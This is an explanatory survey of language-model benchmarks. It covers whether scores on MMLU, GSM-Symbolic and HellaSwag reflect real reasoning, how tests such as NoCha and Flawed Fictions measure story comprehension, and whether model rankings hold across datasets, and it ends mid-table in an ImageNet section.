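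Some of the replies were angry. One commenter called the leaderboard the definitive ranking for all models and argued that the alternatives mostly listed big providers' models, which the providers had prepared for the tests. The commenter added that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their models with others. These developers did lose something, because Hugging Face had tested their models with the same software as Meta's and Alibaba's. A specialized leaderboard covers only one kind of task, and the Arena needs thousands of human votes to rank a model precisely.

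The same commenter thought Hugging Face should have kept the leaderboard and changed its tests every few months. New questions would have made contamination and tuning to the tests harder. But each change would have meant rerunning every model that users still wanted to compare, which had been expensive even for the three tests added in 2023. The commenter suggested covering the cost by moving the largest models to a separate leaderboard, perhaps a paid one. That would have helped, but it would also have ended direct comparisons between those models and small developers' models.

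Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds the data from the leaderboard's first version, so researchers can still look up how a model from 2023 scored on MMLU.

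## What high scores show about reasoning

The Open LLM Leaderboard's archive shows how often a model chose the right answer, but not how the model reached it. A model could answer MMLU's question about a recessive cancer allele in at least four ways. It could recall the answer from its training data, or rule out options such as 1/400, which the question already gives as the share of people with the cancer. It could apply the Hardy-Weinberg formula, which is common in textbook exercises. Or it could work out the answer from how inheritance works, in which case it could also handle a population where the formula doesn't hold.

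A model can earn the same point by recalling the answer, eliminating options, following a familiar procedure or reasoning through the problem, but only reasoning would carry over to an unfamiliar problem. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by changing the test so that one of them stops working. New problems of the same kind, like those in GSM1k, make recalled answers useless. Removing the options prevents elimination, and changing the rules keeps a familiar procedure from working. If the score falls, the model probably relied on whatever the change took away, unless the change also made the test harder. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether it did.

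### Answering without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether four open-weight models could answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Each prompt contained a few solved examples with the questions removed, followed by four new options. A model that needs the question should do no better than a baseline that always picks the most common correct letter. The models did significantly better than this baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test (ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag). The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

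Memorization was an obvious possible explanation. To test for it, the researchers showed the models each question with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. Hardly any did better than the baseline. The test would not detect memorization in a model that had seen the same options in a different order, but it makes simple recall an unlikely explanation.

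The models also seem to have compared the options. When they had to judge each option separately as true or false, they generally did worse on ARC and MMLU than when they saw all four together. Sometimes they could guess the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. They examined 50 ARC items where this led to the right option. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. For one item, the model wrote a question about high demand for lumber and a low supply of trees, when the original was about logging companies that don't replant. Inferring the question from the options takes some reasoning, though not the kind the test was meant to measure.

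In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone and tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields about 10%. If it guessed whenever it could not identify the answer, it identified about 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's extra options were meant to make lucky guesses rarer, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of them, and they may be easy to tell from the correct answers.

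Before its special training, the same small model scored only 23% from the options alone, and a model that can read the question may not need such cues. These figures therefore do not mean that a third of an ordinary model's MMLU-Pro score comes from them.

### Taking away the options

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model receives only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer matches the key in meaning. The second model doesn't need to solve the problem.

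The table shows how well several methods of grading Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH agreed with software that can reliably check written answers to those problems. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Grading method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Score each option as a continuation of the question (cloze) | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
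| Judge each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| A large model grades the written answer without the key | 0.72 |
| A very small model compares the written answer with the key | 0.97 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because it requires a fresh attempt at each problem, while the last two methods grade the same written answer that the software checked. A model that solves about half of these problems won't always solve the same ones. But random variation would produce errors in both directions, and in 85% of the disagreements the model chose the right option but could not produce the right answer unaided.

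On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20% without the answer options, and the best model tested got 60%. In the rankings, Llama 4 Scout dropped noticeably on GPQA Diamond, while some small commercial chat models, such as GPT-4o mini, moved up. These results cover only questions that make sense without options and have a single right answer. That restriction removed more than half of the questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions.

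Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies when they were given answer options. The models typically solved the problem first, and if their answer was not on the list, they tried again or went through the options one by one. So elimination seems to have been mainly a fallback for these models. It still raises scores, because a model can detect a mistake when its first answer is missing from the list, and it has no such list when someone asks a chatbot a question.

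### Changing the rules

A model can also write out a correct solution by following a procedure it has seen thousands of times. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing the usual rules of 11 tasks. In ordinary arithmetic, 14 + 57 = 71. In base 9, the method is the same, but each column carries at nine instead of ten because there is no digit 9. Here 4 + 7 is eleven, or one nine and two left over, so the last digit is 2, the 1 carries, and the answer is 72.

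The table gives GPT-4's scores on five of the tasks, with an instruction to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predict a Python program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
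| Complete a set in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100% | 61.0% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

The chess result is close to the 50% expected from guessing. To check that GPT-4 understood each change, the researchers also asked it much easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. It got 90% of those right, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of the fall in its addition scores. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, as one would expect if practice mattered more than a general grasp of addition.

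However, with 16 solved examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and to 99.9% in base 8, the same as in base 10. GPT-4 could therefore apply an unfamiliar rule fairly reliably after seeing it used, and its initial score understated its ability. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better under the usual rules tended to do better under the changed ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that ordinary benchmarks are still useful.

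Some of the changed tasks may simply be harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. People might also do worse under unfamiliar rules, at least when they are short of time. Wu and colleagues expected people to adapt if they had long enough, but did not test anyone.

### One problem in several versions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made smaller changes. The team, mostly at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models.

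One problem is about a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A version with new numbers takes the same steps to solve. It might charge $0.80 a minute for the first 12 minutes and $0.60 after that, so a 50-minute call would cost 12 × 0.80 + 38 × 0.60 = $32.40.

Other versions remove or add a clause. Without the price drop, the 60-minute call costs 60 × 0.60 = $36. One added clause lowers the price again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, and a second gives a 25% discount on bills above $10. The table shows how the answer changes, along with three models' average scores on all the problems at each level:

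| Version | Cost of the call | Phi-3-mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | $36 | 85.9% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Basic template | $31 | 80.7% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| One clause more | $24 | 63.4% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Two clauses more | $18 | 37.5% | 88.0% | 94.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than really reason. The small Phi-3-mini fits this description fairly well. When they trained its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, it improved slightly on those problems but got worse on problems with two extra clauses.

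That account is much harder to apply to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, because two extra clauses did not lower its score at all. The other models' scores also fell partly because more clauses require more calculations, and even a model that has understood the problem perfectly can make a mistake in any of them.

### How much of the drop was real

Changing only names and numbers had a much smaller effect. Phi-3-mini scored 85% on the 100 original problems and 80.7% on the new versions, but a score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reanalyzed the published scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions. One did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference.

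Two of those four significant results may come from clerical errors in the original table. It lists the same average and standard deviation on the new problems for Gemma 7B as for its instruction-trained version, and the same is true of Llama 3 8B. On the original problems, however, the two versions of Gemma are 17 points apart and the two versions of Llama are 13 points apart.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) later reran 20 of the open-weight models instead of relying on the table. Their analysis did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent questions. Eight models showed a significant change, and Gemma 7B was not among them. Chance alone would produce about one such result among 20 models, so some were clearly sensitive to the changes to the problems.

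Some of the drop came from harder arithmetic rather than poor reasoning. Długosz and colleagues found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Microsoft's Phi-2 stopped showing a drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation except that the models had learned patterns from their training data.

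An ICLR blog post had already pointed out the problem with the numbers in a template about toys. The original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic errors could not explain much of the drop in scores. They checked the calculations in the replies of the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. On a question that takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but its score fell by eight.

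Mirzadeh and colleagues also conceded that most of the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time when only the names change, so any variation is a bad sign. The critics, writing in ICLR Blogposts, answered that people also miscopy numbers and forget to carry. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted this but thought such slips were very rare on problems this simple. Neither side tested people, so this work doesn't show how much the models' inconsistency differs from a student's.

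### Irrelevant clauses

The last version adds a clause that has no bearing on the answer, and the statistical objections do not apply to it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

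All 25 models did significantly worse on problems that included an irrelevant clause. GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4% and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause did not help most of them much. Ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as the size of a kiwi, takes no difficult arithmetic, so these drops were the best evidence in the study that models were turning phrases into operations without considering what the phrases meant.

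But some of the clauses were less clearly irrelevant. In one problem, the solver has to work out how much more ten loaves of sourdough cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a reader could reasonably wonder why it was included.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 test of this explanation. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. On the full set, the drop was about as large as in 2024. GPT-5.5 approved only 117 problems, and on those GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. One approved clause says that four of the boys are siblings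 of some of the girls. A rejected clause says that three baskets in a basketball game were later counted as two-pointers, which would change the score.

GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the same model lost 32 points in the original study. Ambiguity probably explains a good part of that loss. The filter may have exaggerated ambiguity's role, since a clause that one language model easily recognizes as irrelevant is likely to be easy for others too. The two models that judged the clauses also disagreed often, with one approving 12% and the other 36%, although the drop nearly vanished with either selection. Ambiguity doesn't explain the wrong answer to the kiwi question, because the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

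Newer models were also steadier in other reruns. In *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o each scored about 90% on GSM-Symbolic and did similarly well on GSM8K. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. Only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting context.

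Language models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software has confirmed some of the proofs line by line. A model can't recall a proof that nobody had written, or find one by eliminating multiple-choice options. The failures of 2023 and 2024 therefore don't describe the best current systems, and the broad claim that language models can only imitate reasoning is wrong. The experiments are still useful for checking a particular model, especially a small one, because a system's best result doesn't show how often it makes mistakes on easier work.

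### What MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard did not measure

These proofs were hard to predict from the old benchmarks. Rising MMLU scores did show that models were improving, but the scores had stalled by the time the first reasoning models appeared. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, also barely raised GPT-4o's score, so MMLU was a poor guide to what models would achieve by reasoning at length.

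Large models' gains from chain of thought on BIG-Bench Hard were an early sign of where progress would come from. But once the best models were near the maximum score, the benchmark could no longer measure further improvement. GSM8K had the same problem. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the full test and o1-preview scored 94.9%, but o1-preview led by six points on a version with two extra clauses in each problem.

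Short questions also hide differences between models that matter on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. On a five-step question, they succeed 95.1% and 99.5% of the time, a gap small enough for faulty answer keys to obscure. On a 100-step task, they succeed 37% and 90% of the time.

A model can also reach the higher figure by checking its work. If the first model detected and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would be as reliable as the second. Neither MMLU nor BIG-Bench Hard measures this directly, because both score only the final answer. A model that corrects a mistake gets the same point as one that makes none, and a model that detects a mistake but can't fix it gets no points.

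An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that scores 79% could solve the same 79 of 100 problems every time, or it could have a 79% chance of solving each one. In the first case, its score would not vary between sets of equivalent problems, while in the second it would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% over GSM-Symbolic's 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. It was therefore reliable on some problems and unpredictable on others, and a user would need to know which.

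These tests also give a model no credit for questioning the problem. In the sourdough and muffin problem, a careful person might ask whether to count the donated items, or give both answers. The standard scoring for GSM-Symbolic takes the last number in the reply, so a model that did either would get the point only if that number happened to be the intended answer.

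## What the tests capture of narrative comprehension

Following a story also takes reasoning, much of it about what people want and what they know. In Benjamin Stevenson's mystery novel *Everyone on the Train Is a Suspect*, a publisher named Wyatt apologizes to the narrator, Ernest, who doesn't understand why. The reader soon gathers that Wyatt is sorry about a bad review Ernest received, which everyone attributes to McTavish, one of Wyatt's authors. Later it turns out that Ernest's own agent was responsible for it. To explain the apology, a reader has to keep the events in order, connect an effect to its cause, infer what the text only implies, and remember what Wyatt believed even after learning it was false.

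*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) divides story comprehension into 50 aspects under four headings. "Story" covers what happens, including characters, motives and plot. "Narration" covers who tells it and in what style, and "discourse" covers the order and pace of the telling, including suspense. "Situatedness" covers the world outside the text, such as the genre and the author's purpose.

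They reviewed 78 benchmarks and estimated that existing ones cover about 27% of the scheme. Among those with available data, 19 dealt with the story itself and only two with narration. Nearly all accept a single correct answer, which suits a question about where a scene takes place better than one about what the story means. The 27% figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured how much each aspect matters, and following the plot is surely more important than spotting an allusion.

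### Exams, summaries and fables

None of MMLU's 57 subjects is about understanding fiction, yet Hamilton and colleagues, using an automatic classifier, estimate that one in three of its questions contains a story. This makes sense for questions like the one about the salesman and the buried explosive, which has a character, an event and a cause. Professional law makes up about 11% of the test, and many of its questions describe a case in this way. A model has to follow the events, but the question states them outright in a few sentences, and the difficult part is the law. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, likewise observe that MMLU doesn't assess the implied meanings and social dynamics found in stories.

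HELM came closer, because one of its core scenarios was NarrativeQA, a set of 46,765 questions about books and film scripts. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) gave online workers plot summaries from Wikipedia and asked them to write questions for students who had read the full work. The workers never saw the books or scripts, so they could not ask about a single sentence in them. A model can answer the questions using either the summary or the full text.

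One question is how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. The summary says Dana "has had a son, Oscar". In the script, Dana parks a buggy, and a man makes faces at the baby in it and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there, Ms. Barrett." A model reading the script has to find this scene among tens of thousands of words and infer the relationship.

Liang and colleagues gave models only NarrativeQA's summaries, which average about 650 tokens, compared with roughly 60,000 for the full works. They used one question per work. About 44% of the dataset's answers appear word for word in the summaries, so a model could often copy the answer. HELM's NarrativeQA scores therefore reflect how well models read short plot summaries. Using the summaries did avoid a fault that *L-Eval* (2023) found in the full version, where some questions are about a main character who never appears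 in the accompanying text. This could happen if a book had been paired with the wrong summary.

HELM scored the replies with F1, the measure of word overlap also used for DROP. It combines precision (P), the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that are in the reply:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With "her son" as the reference, some possible replies would score as follows:

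| Reply | Right? | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her son | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Oscar is her son | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| her brother | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Dana is Oscar's mother | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NarrativeQA has a second reference answer for most questions, which makes such errors less common. Averaged over many questions, F1 can still separate a good model from a poor one, but a difference of a few points may come from how briefly each model answers.

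BIG-bench included small tasks on fables and short mysteries, and Hamilton and colleagues estimate that one in seven of its questions contains a story. These tasks had little influence on how people ranked models because they were a small part of the collection and BIG-Bench Hard left them out.

### HellaSwag's short scenes

The first Open LLM Leaderboard used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short scene. In an example from *HellaSwag* (2019), a woman is chasing a dog around outside, trying to give it a bath. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. Choosing this ending takes some understanding of what the dog wants, as well as some knowledge of baths. But only about a third of the questions come from video descriptions, as this one does. The rest come from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions, and have hardly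 any plot.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, first released as "What the HellaSwag?", Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) examined all 10,042 questions in the public HellaSwag set that evaluators use. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the faults and had people check a sample. The checkers agreed with Gemini's labels about as often as they agreed with each other. About 8% of the questions had more than one correct ending, and 85% had wrong endings that were utterly implausible. One wrong ending recommends changing a car seat's color by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". An early GPT model generated the wrong endings, and models from 2019 chose them more often than later models do.

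The researchers then removed the scene, leaving only the four endings, much as Balepur and colleagues had done. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the question text "does not contribute to the task", but their own results contradict this. With log-likelihood scoring, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B got about 84% right with the scene and 62% without it. Still, 62% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, which weakens the test's construct validity. Much of a high HellaSwag score can come from recognizing well-formed text, and the rest depends on scenes a few sentences long.

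### How MuSR builds a murder mystery

*MuSR* (2023) describes how software constructs the murder mysteries used in the leaderboard's second version. The software starts with three facts about each suspect. The murderer's three facts establish means, motive and opportunity. An innocent suspect lacks at least one of these and may have a suspicious fact instead, such as belonging to a gang.

The software then expands each fact into a reasoning tree. For example, one fact might be that a suspect had the opportunity to kill someone in a study. The next level down might be that the suspect had a key to the study, and the level below that might give the reason the suspect had it. A language model writes the story from the details at the bottom of the tree, and the solver has to work back up to the three facts.

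Solving MuSR's murder mysteries requires combining scattered clues with common sense, more than HellaSwag or HELM's summaries do. But the culprit is always the suspect with the means, motive and opportunity, so a solver who knows the rule can check each suspect for all three. The answer never depends on who tells the story, on a character changing, or on a late discovery that gives earlier events a new meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training Olmo 3 on near-copies of half of MuSR's problems raised its score equally on the other half, which the problems' common pattern may explain.

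### True and false claims about whole novels

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) introduced a much more demanding test, NoCha, in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They asked people who had recently read a novel to write pairs of nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. The test has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, all but four from 2023 or 2024. In an example on NoCha's website, a character named Nusis in a fantasy novel examines a key. One claim is that she can't work out what type of portal the key opens, and the other is that she can. The first is true, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

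The model receives the entire book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that always answers "true" scores zero. Every open-weight model scored below 25%, and some of them strongly favored one answer, which can push a score below that of random guessing.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best result in 2024, getting 55.8% of pairs right, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4%. The human score of 97.4% is not directly comparable because it is based on single claims, of which a second reader of the same book labeled 148 out of 152 correctly. GPT-4o got about 77% of single claims right, some 20 points below the human score. If people's mistakes were spread at random, they would get about 95% of pairs right.

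NoCha also showed that "needle in a haystack", a common test of long-text ability, had measured little of that ability. In this test, researchers hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model to retrieve it. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo had found the sentence every time, but a later version got only 40.2% of NoCha's pairs right.

Models did worst on pairs that required evidence from across the book (41.6%) and best when a sentence or two was enough (59.8%). The second figure comes from only about 15 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Accuracy also differed by genre, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction such as fantasy, where a reader has to learn the rules of the story's world from the book. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use general knowledge when a story is set in the real world, though the claims about speculative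 books may also have been harder.

GPT-4o wrongly rejected the claim that Wyatt apologized because he believed McTavish had written the review, on the grounds that the agent was responsible for it. GPT-4o had found the relevant fact but confused what was true with what Wyatt believed. Three of the researchers also checked its explanations for books they had read, and found errors in 15 of the 69 that accompanied correct answers.

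*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best score had risen to 67.4% by February 2025, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview. Pham, Chang and Iyyer also tried to train small models for the task. They had language models reduce novels to chapter outlines, write true and false claims from the outlines, and explain the answers. After training on 16,000 of these claims, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Claims written by human readers often depend on details that an outline leaves out. Tests built from summaries, such as NarrativeQA, are probably easier for the same reason.

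### Books the model already knows

NoCha relies on recent novels because models have often learned about older ones in training. *Speak, Memory* (2023) had already investigated which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized. Even a model that has neither memorized a novel's text nor seen the test questions may have learned the answers from plot summaries, reviews and student essays. Its score is then a poor measure of how well it can read an unfamiliar story.

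Changing characters' names does little to stop a model from identifying a novel. *∞Bench* (2024) replaced the main characters' names in its novels, but GPT-4 Turbo identified the originals and pointed out the changes when Karpinska and colleagues showed it excerpts.

Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, measured the problem by asking GPT-4o questions from several tests without giving it the books. They also tested it with excerpts that a search program had selected. The table includes DetectiveQA, which uses detective novels, the four classic novels that make up NoCha's public sample, and PRELUDE, the researchers' own test:

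| Test | Guessing | GPT-4o without the book | GPT-4o with excerpts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 | near 100 (assumed) |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| NarrativeQA, full works | 7.1 | 36.1 | 23.9 | 64.3 |
| NoCha, public sample | 50.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 82.0 |

NoCha's figures here are for single claims, so guessing would score 50%. On both NoCha's classics and NarrativeQA, GPT-4o did better from memory than with excerpts. Most of the samples had only about 100 questions, but a score of 80% without the book is far too high to be luck.

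Recent books solve the problem only for a while. Karpinska and colleagues have kept most of NoCha private, but they can't keep the novels, or what people write about them, out of later training data. A model trained in 2026 may know the plots of books from 2023, so its NoCha score would not be strictly comparable with GPT-4o's unless the researchers have added newer books, as they promised.

### Finding plot holes

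Changing the story itself makes memory less useful. For their test Flawed Fictions, Ahuja and colleagues planted contradictions in old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. They call a statement a continuity error if the rest of the story, together with what readers ordinarily believe about the world, implies that it is false.

If a tale begins with a soldier who has lost an arm, a language model picks out that fact and rewrites the whole tale as if he had both. Software then joins the original opening to the rewritten middle and end, in which the soldier might row a boat with two oars. A check then removes versions where the change doesn't cause a contradiction, and at least three people read each remaining story. They accepted about 70%, which left 207 flawed stories. The test also includes 207 unaltered stories, and the model being tested has to say whether each story contains an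 error.

| | Short stories (average 731 words) | Longer stories (average 2,703 words) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 64% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 53% |
| Always answering "no error" | 50% | 51% |

The human score comes from nine English students who read 50 of the short stories, so it is a rough estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human score but made different mistakes. Models took a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost track of how many characters were alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. People rarely made such reasoning errors and mostly overlooked details. Giving o1 more time to reason didn't help.

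Most models scored close to chance on the longer stories. No people took that part of the test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models, since human readers also forget more details when a story is longer.

Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for contradictions in models' writing, with a second step to verify its findings. It flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until its brothers wake it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. The rates are unreliable because the detector was wrong roughly a quarter of the time on the short stories, but the dragon example is a real error. *Lost in Stories* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark for whether models stay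 consistent when they write long stories, which is a different skill from understanding someone else's story.

### Prequels and very long novels

PRELUDE also uses familiar books, but its items are invented events from characters' lives before the novel begins. Language models wrote the events, and annotators who knew the book well judged whether each was consistent with it. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studies an Indian medical text that makes him an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi. No website discusses these events. Of the 795 items, 88% require evidence from more than one part of the book.

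People averaged 81.7 on an F1 score that weights consistent and contradictory items equally, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 65.1. The gap was wider when the researchers also checked the reasoning. On a sample of 100 items, people gave a correct answer for a valid reason 79% of the time, while the best AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research, did so 51% of the time.

This comparison favored the people, who had read the books before and could consult them. Models received either no text from the book or excerpts totaling about 20,000 tokens, while the average book has 408,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro got its best score with no text. PRELUDE is therefore good evidence that models can't solve the task from memory and excerpts, but not that they would fail if given the whole book.

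*SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese, and found that supplying the whole book could work far better than retrieving excerpts. Most models still struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. The questions come from an automated process that draws on sources such as Wikipedia, so they probably favor prominent events. Models are also most likely to know novels with their own Wikipedia pages already.

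A question with a fixed answer can't show what a reader considers important in a book. *Attention Flows* (2026) compared human and model summaries of 150 novels and traced which parts of each novel they drew on. The models' summaries differed systematically from the human ones in both style and coverage. Right-or-wrong questions would miss these differences, which aren't necessarily failures of understanding, since two good readers can summarize a novel differently.

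### How far a general score predicts story understanding

A low score on a general benchmark is a fairly good sign that a model will do poorly on tests of narrative comprehension. The small open-weight models that trailed on MMLU also scored at or below chance on NoCha, and several were near chance on Flawed Fictions. High scores are much less informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were half a point apart on MMLU when they answered directly, but 15.6 points apart on the same 617 NoCha pairs. MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, gave a better indication of the difference, with GPT-4o ahead by 8.9 points using chain of thought. But this is only one pair of models, and their order on the two tests may have matched by chance.

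The story tests also sometimes rank models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the short stories in Flawed Fictions, but on NoCha it scored 41.0%, below the older Claude 3 Opus. Finding a planted contradiction in a two-page fairy tale and keeping track of a 400-page novel may be largely separate skills, in which case no single score could predict both.

Hamilton and colleagues ran three open-weight models on seven narrower tests, which covered topics such as the order of events and the connections between characters. Llama 3 8B had the highest average score (37.3%), and GPT-OSS 20B, a larger and newer model, had the lowest (26.5%). But GPT-OSS scored exactly 100% on one test and 0% on two others, and these scores look more like a problem with the answer format than a reflection of the model's ability. It also often gave no readable answer on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

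These studies cover too few models to establish how closely general ability and story understanding are related. Most of their detailed scores also come from models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the gaps they found between models and people may have narrowed or closed since.

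## 2024 to 2026: Whether rankings hold up when scores do not

Kostić and colleagues found that rewording MMLU's questions lowers models' scores but hardly changes their order. This fits the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another but the order of the models often does. Hardt (2024) discussed the external validity of rankings, which is whether they hold under conditions other than those of the original test, in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, a talk at a machine learning conference.

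In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concedes the common complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and depend on workers who see little of the profit. Hardt still thinks they have driven progress in the field, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Models improved even though machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock it away so that nobody can fit a model to it by trial and error. Hardt explains this by arguing that the lasting product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not the scores.

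Hardt (2026) addresses this question in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published in October. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers current AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

### New photographs for old models

The best evidence for Hardt's argument comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that models sort into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet easily beat the other programs on it and set off a boom in deep learning. Researchers then competed on the same photographs for years, so they might have fitted their models to those particular photographs.

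Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a second test set. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the site that had supplied the originals, and had online workers label them under the original instructions. The table shows five of the models they tested:

| Model | Original photographs | New photographs | Original rank | New rank |
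|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
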